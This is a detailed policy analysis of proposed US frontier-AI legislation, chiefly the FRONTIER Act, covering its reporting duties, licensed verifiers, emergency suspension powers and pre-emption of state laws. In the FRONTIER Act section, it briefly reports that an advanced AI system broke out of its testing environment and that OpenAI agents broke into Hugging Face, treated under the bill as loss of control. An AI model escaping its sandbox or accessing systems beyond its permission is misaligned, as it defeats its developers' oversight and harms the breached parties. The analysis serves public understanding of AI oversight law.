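The bill that Senate negotiators were drafting in September 2026 would go beyond reporting. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, led the talks with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Stan's account of a Reuters report, the bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

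The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Without a text, it is unclear whether developers would have to send the government regular reports, though officials could hardly judge a model unsafe without information about it.

On September 16 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. The coalition argued that transparency is not enough without binding standards. That is also the best argument against Moran's bill, under which a company could report a dangerous capability on time and still release the model.

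In October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft bill with a narrower blocking power, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relayed a Politico report. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and could do so only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Outside evaluators, paid by the developers, would have 72 hours to tell Commerce if they found such a risk. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's.

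The most recent proposal, by contrast, would leave room for state laws. On November 19 Jacobs, Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, whose state had shelved an AI bill after the White House opposed it, said the act would let Utah set its own safeguards.

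Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which NIST would lead model testing (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Beyer said he and his colleagues were still seeking advice on the text of their bill. They have little time to introduce it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The bills from Beyer, Hawley and Moran will expire then, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control.

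## The FRONTIER Act: a federal version of the state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. It borrows more from the laws of California, New York and Illinois than any other bill in Congress does. It would also let the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model, a power that neither Biden's order nor any state law provides. In exchange, states could no longer enforce their own frontier AI laws. Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill to let stricter state laws stand, but Obernolte has not agreed to the change.

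### From the Great American AI Act to H.R. 9925

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The 269-page draft also covered school curricula, worker retraining, fraud and federal research. In an op-ed published with it, they argued that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties," according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). LawAI called it a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it." Obernolte, who had supported the failed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, accepted real duties for developers, and Trahan accepted limits on the states even though she wanted more oversight.

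Those limits drew most of the criticism. For three years, states could not have enforced any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model, though they could still have regulated how people use one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that many laws affect both. A state law on chatbots, for example, might require a company to change how it trains or tests the model behind them. According to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office acknowledged that the freeze would apply to a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on labeling AI-made content.

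It seems the draft would override state frontier laws such as the one in Illinois, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the freeze to affect those laws more than any others, and, according to Saxena, Trahan's office described the draft as federalizing them.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the text. They also split the draft into 11 bills, because as a single bill it might have gone to eight House committees. The safety rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which changed them considerably:

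| | Draft, June 2026 | H.R. 9925, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate AI model development | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Smallest developers covered | Over $50 million in annual revenue | Any developer above 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
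| Registration | None | Every year |
| Assessment by licensed verifiers | All large developers | Very large developers only |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None |
| Who oversees developers | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, Lori Trahan's office stressed that the sponsors had narrowed the pre-emption clause. They had narrowed its subject but also made it permanent. Under the draft, states would have regained their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the federal duties would have expired at the same time.

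### Three tiers of developer

The text of the bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides companies into three groups:

- a **frontier developer** has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations;
- a **large frontier developer** has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months;
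- a **very large frontier developer** has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the same period.

Each group has all the duties of the groups below it. Companies include their affiliates' figures and check the totals on the first day of every month. The spending test counts the cost of developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, but apparently not the cost of running finished models for customers.

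The published text gives the compute threshold as "10✖26," which would be 260 operations. This is presumably a printing error, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office gives 10^26. A mistake in the definition of an affiliate could do more harm. The definition covers only companies linked "through an intermediary," so, read literally, a laboratory owned directly by its parent company would not have to count the parent's revenue.

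The spending test partly closes a gap in the state laws, which count only revenue. A laboratory that spends $2 billion over three years and sells $60 million worth of services would be a large developer under the bill, but not under the California, New York or Illinois laws, which require more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with no sales would still escape the main duties, however much it spent, because a company must meet both the spending and revenue tests.

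Conversely, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $500 million on AI over three years would count as large under the state laws but not under the bill. If the bill displaced those laws, that company would no longer need a safety framework.

### Duties copied from the states, with some changes

| Duty | Who has it | Closest state model | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | California | Small developers can also be fined |
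| Incident report within 72 hours | All frontier developers | New York, Illinois | Covers theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt |
| Warning within 24 hours of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | California | Goes to a law enforcement agency |
| Published framework | Large | California | Commerce sets minimum requirements |
| Annual compliance audit | Large | Illinois | Covers only compliance with the framework |
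| Registration, renewed every year | Large | New York, Illinois | Applies nationwide; fine of $10,000 a day |
| Summary of risks from internal use every three months | Large | California, New York | Goes to Commerce |
| Assessment of whether precautions are adequate | Very large | None | Done by licensed verifiers at least every six months |

The changes to incident reporting are probably the most valuable part of the bill. A developer would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that foreign spies had copied a model's weights. The three state laws require such a report only if someone is hurt, and the 2023 order did not specifically require one.

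The bill also treats help with a "cyber weapon" the same way as help with a biological weapon. It would therefore cover some attacks that California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out because a human directs the model throughout.

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's six sponsors, said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). She was evidently referring to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident as a loss of control. The bill's exception for behavior that a test was designed to provoke covers only deception.

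The 24-hour rule is less well drafted. The 72-hour duty to report to Commerce applies "except as provided" in the paragraph on imminent risks, which mentions only law enforcement. A company could therefore argue that it need not tell Commerce about its most urgent incidents once it has reported them to law enforcement.

A frontier developer that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. For the most likely offense, a daily fine is tougher than the state penalties. A company that published its framework thirty days late could owe $30 million under the bill, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Future of Privacy Forum, however, thought similar penalties in the June draft might be weaker than the states', because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day.

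The bill is weaker than SB 53 on misleading statements. California prohibits large developers from making any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, wherever it appears, while the bill covers only statements in transparency reports that the developer knew were false. A company could exaggerate its precautions in its framework without breaking this rule, though an auditor might notice that it wasn't following the framework.

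### What Commerce would receive, and who would read it

The Under Secretary would write the regulations, receive the reports, keep the public register of large developers and license the verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official.

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer that redacts part of a published document to send the Under Secretary the full version. A Commerce official could then see whether the company had removed a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, and Illinois lets companies redact even the copies of audit reports they send to the state.

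The bill contradicts itself on audit reports. One clause requires companies to send Commerce a redacted copy and another gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted copy on request, but the general rule on redactions seems to require an unredacted one. The bill also exempts verifiers' assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports or unredacted frameworks. To withhold those, officials would have to rely on that law's ordinary exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

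Commerce would learn slightly more about training from the registration duty than New York does from its own, because the federal duty would apply nationwide. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts its first training run above 10^26 operations. If it also met the revenue and spending tests, it would have 90 days to register once the law was fully in force. Commerce would therefore learn of a new frontier developer, possibly after the run had finished, but would not learn of later runs.

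State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and risk summaries, and could sue developers under the federal law. California's attorney general might therefore be able to seek larger fines than under SB 53. A state would have to wait if the US attorney general had already sued over the same violation.

Reading all this material requires staff, but the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no money except registration fees, which are meant to cover the cost of registration. The June draft, by contrast, authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

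### Minimum requirements for frameworks

The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. No state sets such a minimum, so under state law each company chooses its own danger thresholds and precautions.

The effect would depend on the rules the Under Secretary wrote. Requiring every framework to include its danger thresholds would add little, but requiring developers to test whether a model could help with biological weapons before their own staff use it would fill a gap that the 2023 order also left. The act requires the regulations to address each of the framework's listed subjects, which allows either approach.

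It is also uncertain whether the minimum requirements could be enforced. The sponsors' summary describes frameworks as "conforming to" them, but section 4, which creates the duty to have a framework, does not mention them. Fines apply to violations of section 4, so a developer whose framework covered every subject in that section but ignored the regulations could argue that it owed no fine.

### Verifiers who judge whether precautions are good enough

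Very large developers would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). Its annual audit would check whether the company keeps its promises, as in Illinois. The IVO would also judge whether those promises are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally.

The procedure has several steps:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends an assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, listing any weaknesses and how to correct them.
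2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do about them.
3. Within another 7 days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer sends Commerce its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment.

If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report that too. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

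Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody knows how to measure either with any precision. If a model could speed up the search for new medicines and also help someone engineer a pandemic, an IVO would have to compare lives that might be saved with lives that might be lost, with little data on either. Because the bill does not set a maximum level of risk, an IVO that was optimistic about the medicines could approve a model with a serious chance of causing a disaster.

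A bad assessment would not automatically keep a model off the market. The developer would have to respond to each recommendation, but the bill does not clearly require it to follow them. Pressure to follow them would come from publication and the possibility of an emergency order. If an IVO found that inadequate precautions posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

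The developer would still choose and pay its IVO, as in Illinois, but federal licensing reduces the IVO's temptation to be lenient. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a good solution. But IVOs would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The immunity might persuade more firms to enter a small and risky market, but losing the license would be almost the only penalty for carelessness.

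These assessments could also take a long time to start. Very large developers would not need an IVO until one year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take a client. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but not for granting a license, so an administration that opposed the requirement could delay it indefinitely.

### Thresholds that can only go up

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, whereas Biden's order let Commerce change its technical thresholds in either direction.

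This rule protects smaller companies from gradually coming under the law as computing gets cheaper. But it is a poor fit for the danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training compute. The bill itself requires the Under Secretary to consider such improvements when setting the thresholds. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could one day help a novice make a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could do nothing about its developer without a new act of Congress.

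### Emergency orders to suspend a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary would normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if there was no time. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which Commerce would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it with new findings each time. Congress would receive every order within three days.

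Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not get around a suspension by making a small change. The maximum fine for violating an order would be $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

The word "imminent" limits this power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of great harm. A Secretary could argue that any model carrying such a chance today poses a present risk, even if the harm might be years away.

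Courts could not review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in June 2026, and a shutdown of similar length under section 8 could begin and end before a judge reviewed it. Anthropic's draft bill would have required Commerce to go to a judge first.

Section 8 would still give developers more protection than they had in June. It would require Commerce to explain its reasons and state the conditions for lifting an order. It would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether that would have prevented the action against Fable 5. Commerce relied partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence services might get the model, and it could try to present that as a separate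 ground. But the bill covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court could examine whether the official explanation was the real one.

### What section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. According to Lori Trahan's office, the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for the AI systems their own agencies buy.

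The word "new" makes the clause less certain than the summary suggests. If "new" refers to obligations a state creates after the federal law passes, California could argue that it can still enforce SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. If it means obligations beyond those in the federal law, a state could perhaps keep rules that duplicate the federal ones. The sponsors' description would help the companies in court, but judges look first at the wording of the clause.

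The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, which limits the state transparency and audit rules it would block. But it would also block state rules on reporting "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," without restricting this to frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to enforce a law requiring the maker of a small medical chatbot to report dangerous failures, even though the FRONTIER Act would impose no duties on that company.

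The bill's timing is also a problem. Frameworks, audits and registration would become federal requirements a year after the bill passed, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. Section 9 has no such delay, so as written, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement up to a year before the federal one began.

SB 53's protections for employees would probably remain in force under the FRONTIER Act, because they concern what an employee reports rather than what the developer discloses. They matter more now that the sponsors have left whistleblower protections out of the federal bill.

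### The case against pre-emption

A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter on June 16 opposing the draft's three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court," Broadband Breakfast reported. The concern is reasonable even for a narrow clause, because a company could make a state spend years defending a law without having a strong argument that section 9 blocks it.

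Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's failed frontier AI bill, was one of the signatories. At a panel on December 1, he was still criticizing the June draft's three-year freeze and called three years "a lifetime in AI," according to Keith. His objection applies even more strongly to H.R. 9925 as introduced, which has no time limit. The federal bill would block the core of Fiefia's Utah bill but not the part on protecting children from chatbots.

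Fiefia is less opposed to the bill than he sounds. At the same panel, he said states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Section 9 of the bill divides authority in roughly the same way.

Other opponents objected to pre-emption more generally. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued, in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, that state legislators had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled, and that "tying their hands would be a generational mistake." Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejected any attempt to stop states from protecting workers. According to the Washington Examiner, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling"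 and gave up child safety and civil rights laws for nothing.

Haworth's first point was accurate. The second left out what the draft provided in return, including incident reports and licensed auditors. The draft also preserved laws on how people use AI. The second point fits H.R. 9925 even less well, because that version explicitly protects state rules for minors.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because it would have kept states from passing even light transparency rules. It endorsed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed that restriction. Trahan's office publicized the endorsement, but the reasons the group gave match the changes to the bill. LawAI had also argued that Congress should reject the June version, but that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step."

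The June draft also met considerable resistance in Congress. The co-chairs of House Democrats' commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Lieu had previously led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

### The case for one standard

The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, two technology trade groups, supported the June draft. Houchin argued that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the United States fall behind China. On the December panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. He mentioned laws that require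 websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so.

The example is apt, but it comes from online child safety, which section 9 leaves to the states. Small businesses do not train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the companies that train them face three similar state laws. The patchwork for frontier developers is still mostly a prediction about what other states will do.

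A better argument for a national law is that the federal government can do more with the information. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the FBI and the NSA could investigate and warn other developers in a way that California's Office of Emergency Services could not. The Commerce Department could also compare reports from every developer in the country. Neither advantage requires states to stop collecting their own reports. Pre-emption mainly saves companies from filing several times, which is a small burden for firms of this size.

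Republican support may still have depended on pre-emption. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued at the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. A strong federal law would then make weaker state laws largely irrelevant without banning them. But it would be hard to persuade members who want relief from state laws to vote for the federal one.

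### Trahan's rewrite

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version. Under what the summary calls "floor preemption," the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text was still unpublished on November 29.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would require reports on more kinds of incidents. It would also set new disclosure and audit rules for developers that use AI to build its own successors largely without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement. H.R. 9925 does not address this process directly, and Moran's incident reporting bill does so only when a model shows the ability without prompting.

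A federal floor would be simple to apply to deadlines. The federal 72-hour limit for reporting an incident would replace California's 15-day limit, but a state that required reports within 48 hours could keep its rule. Other provisions would be harder to compare. Illinois audits are broader than those in H.R. 9925 because they cover transparency reports and risk summaries as well as the framework. But Illinois has no equivalent of the federal licensing system for verifiers, and it requires no report when weights are stolen without injury. Officials who compared the laws as a whole would find it hard to say which one protects people more. If they compared them clause by clause, the Illinois audit requirement could survive but its incident rule could not.

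Trahan's text will therefore have to specify whether to compare whole laws or individual clauses, and who makes the comparison. A vague test would leave these questions to the courts. A floor could add a federal law while leaving the state laws largely in place, which would give the industry much less reason to support the bill. The Computer and Communications Industry Association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office had quoted praising the July version.

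Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by December 1, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. He had agreed to audits, incident reports and emergency orders in a bill that gave the industry a single standard. The rewrite keeps those duties but removes most of what his side got in return, so his reluctance is understandable.

### Prospects after the midterms

H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). At a broadband industry conference in September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and for Congress to combine the pieces of the original draft for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. Like the other pending bills, H.R. 9925 will expire in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

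In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Trahan will no longer need a Republican partner to get a bill through the House in the next Congress, which helps explain why she can proceed without Obernolte.

In the Senate, ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He has asked Congress for a light national standard that displaces state laws, but Trahan's rewrite would impose a heavier one and leave the strictest state laws in place.

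House Democrats also have to decide who will write AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special AI committee, but Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority. Trahan's bill will compete with the SAFE AI outline from Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy, which takes a similar approach to state laws.

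The elections could eventually make the industry more willing to bargain. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships, so more states may pass frontier AI laws in 2027. If differences between those laws make compliance expensive, developers might accept stricter federal duties in return for a single standard. A federal floor would still let states add stricter rules, so Trahan would probably have to offer at least some of the pre-emption she just removed.

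## Which reporting duties survived, which were dropped and which are new

The FRONTIER Act takes most of its reporting duties from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It is less clear how much those laws took from Biden's order. The threshold of 10^26 operations is the only part of the order's section 4.2 that appears in them unchanged. Large developers still have to describe their security and test results, but in less detail, usually later, and to a different audience. None of the three laws requires anyone to report training plans, computing clusters or foreign cloud customers.

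### The duties side by side

California and New York have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois differs little, so one column of the table covers all three states. California's law is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, except for the framework and audit requirements in Illinois, which start a year later. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the table shows it as introduced. The last column shows what became of each element of the 2023 order in the state laws.

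| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Fate of the 2023 element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained on biological data | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | Kept; lower biological threshold dropped |
| Size test | None | Main duties only above $500 million in revenue the previous year | Main duties only above $50 million in revenue and from $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Changed |
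| When reporting starts | When a company plans a model | Mostly at release | Within 90 days of qualifying as a large developer | Changed |
| Who receives it | Commerce, in confidence | The public and state agencies | The public, Commerce, and states that opt in | Changed |
| Training plans | Reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Dropped |
| Security of model weights | Protective measures, and who owns and possesses the weights | General description in the published framework | The same | Changed; ownership and possession dropped |
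| Test results | All relevant red-team results | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, from large developers | Assessments and their results | Changed |
| Computing clusters | Existence, location and capacity | Not reportable | Not reportable | Dropped |
| Foreign cloud customers | Commerce to propose a reporting rule | Not reportable | Not reportable | Dropped |
| Incidents | No separate duty | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two | Within 72 hours | New |
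| Internal use | Covered, because release made no difference | Summaries every three months, from large developers | The same | Changed |
| Audits | None | Illinois only, every year from 2028 | Every year, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | New |
| Registration | None | New York and Illinois | Every year | New |
| Highest penalty | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | $1 million in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in the other two | $1 million per day | Changed |

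Some of the duties marked "changed" differ greatly from the originals. Under the order, Commerce could have asked for the result of every relevant red-team test, reassuring or alarming. A large developer in California publishes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Suppose its testers find that a model can break into the networks of small businesses but could not cause anything near $1 billion in damage. The company would have had to give Commerce that result, because the order listed the discovery of software vulnerabilities as a subject. In California, it could reasonably leave the finding out of its summary.

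Publication also limits what companies will write about security. In a confidential report, a developer can tell officials which employees are able to copy the model's weights and which weaknesses it hasn't fixed yet. Publishing those details would help thieves, and the state laws let developers redact them. The public still gained something, because it would have seen nothing under the order.

### One company under each set of rules

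The size tests matter more than they seem to in the table. Larkspur, an invented California company, has customers in all three states, $300 million in yearly revenue and no affiliates. It has spent $4 billion on AI over the past three years and is planning its first training run above the threshold, at 2 × 10^26 operations.

The three states would treat Larkspur as an ordinary frontier developer because its revenue is below $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be a large one, since it has spent four times the $1 billion minimum and easily passes the revenue test. The order had no size test, so Larkspur would have had to report in full. The next table assumes that the order and the 2024 draft rule had survived and that the FRONTIER Act was fully in force. It leaves out laws that apply to companies of every kind, such as those on data breaches.

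| | 2023 order and draft rule | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Tells Commerce about the planned run, its security, and any large cluster it owns | Nothing | Nothing |
| During training | Updates Commerce every quarter | Nothing, unless a critical safety incident occurs | Registers with Commerce, publishes a framework and hires an auditor, all within 90 days |
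| Internal use | Gives Commerce its red-team results | Nothing | Sends Commerce a summary of its risk assessments every three months |
| Release | No separate report | Publishes a basic transparency report | Publishes a transparency report that includes risk assessments |
| Theft of weights, with nobody hurt | Probably has to update Commerce on who possesses the weights | Nothing | Tells Commerce within 72 hours |

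Only the order would have made Larkspur report before training. Suppose it planned to start on June 1. Under the draft rule, the notice due on January 15 would have covered the next six months, so Commerce would have heard about the run four and a half months in advance. On a cluster at the order's threshold, running at a third of its peak speed, training would take about ten weeks and end around August 10. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkspur would have until August 30 to register, so Commerce might not learn the company's name until almost three weeks after the model was finished.

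Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard. For a company of Larkspur's size, that standard consists of a transparency report and a duty to report certain incidents. The transparency report would give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but Larkspur would not have to mention a test in which the model helped someone design a pathogen. Larkspur could not lie about such a danger, because no frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers can be fined for doing so. Officials might still hear of the test from an employee, since California and Illinois protect safety staff at frontier developers of any size.

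Unlike the state laws, the US House text of the FRONTIER Act would let Larkspur postpone publishing its report if it first shared a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as Commerce had the report by the time the model was shared. This would fit a case like Anthropic's first release of Mythos, which went to selected partners who needed to fix their systems. In California, a developer that gave partners a model to use would have to publish its report at that point, though it could redact it.

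If spies copied Larkspur's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft to any of the three states. If the theft later led to an injury, the company would have to tell California within 15 days and New York and Illinois within 72 hours, but none of the three laws sets a fine for a developer of its size that fails to report.

A theft in the middle of the run would be harder to classify. All three states define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If the weights were stolen when Larkspur was 40 percent of the way through training, only 8 × 10^25 operations would have been used. The company could argue that these were not the weights of a frontier model, so it had nothing to report even if people died. The FRONTIER Act uses the same words, so the same argument could defeat its stricter rule on theft. The argument might well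 fail in court, because the laws also refer to a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that a model can count before it is finished. The order avoided the problem by covering planned models and the protection of the training process.

If the new model raised Larkspur's revenue to $900 million in 2027, Larkspur would become a large frontier developer under the state laws in January 2028. Until then, it could sell a very capable model for most of a year without publishing a framework, because the test is based only on revenue from the previous calendar year.

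California has an advisory procedure that could lead to a better test. Its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The department must consider whether "large frontier developer" still covers "well-resourced frontier developers," a description that fits a company with $4 billion to spend on AI. It must also take account of thresholds in federal law and aim for definitions that companies can apply before they start training.

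### How 10^26 reached the states

The wording of the computing threshold is the best evidence that the state laws are based on the order. The Biden administration set it at "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations," and the laws of California, New York and Illinois use the same twelve words. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and counts only floating-point operations, so legislators who started from it would have written something else.

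The order's compute threshold came to California through SB 1047, which Senator Wiener introduced in February 2024, a little over three months after Biden signed the order. The campaign for the bill cited the order in support. Wiener kept the threshold when he added reporting duties to SB 53 in July 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) found the same threshold in both of his bills and in New York's RAISE Act.

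Later legislators mostly copied one another. The final RAISE Act adopted California's definition of a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modeled on the California and New York laws. In *A view from DC*, an opinion column for a privacy professionals' association, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would "nationalize the model that is being hammered out in the states." He also thought it was probably no coincidence that the draft appeared so soon after the Illinois legislature passed its audit requirement.

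Two other parts of SB 53 resemble the order. Both texts define a model weight as a "numerical parameter" that "helps determine" what a model does with its inputs. Both also list the same three dangers in the same sequence: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The shared list is weaker evidence of borrowing than the shared definition, because by 2025 almost everyone who wrote about catastrophic risks from AI used some version of that list.

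The Office of Senate Floor Analyses traced SB 53 to SB 1047, Newsom's veto and the governor's working group, and did not mention Biden's order in its account of the background. In the same analysis, Wiener justified the threshold by the cost of reaching it, explaining that the companies above it spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Nothing in the analysis shows that the threshold had once been federal policy. Still, the wording SB 53 shares with the order is hard to explain unless it came from the order.

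### The published frameworks came from the companies

The order is probably not the source of the duties themselves. It did not require anyone to publish anything or maintain a safety policy, but several AI companies had already written such policies.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed the order. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and committed the company to stronger precautions as its models reached them. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. SB 53 requires frameworks with the same basic structure: thresholds, tests of whether a model has reached them, and precautions that depend on the results.

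Governments then turned this practice into an international promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework was to set out the thresholds at which the company would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

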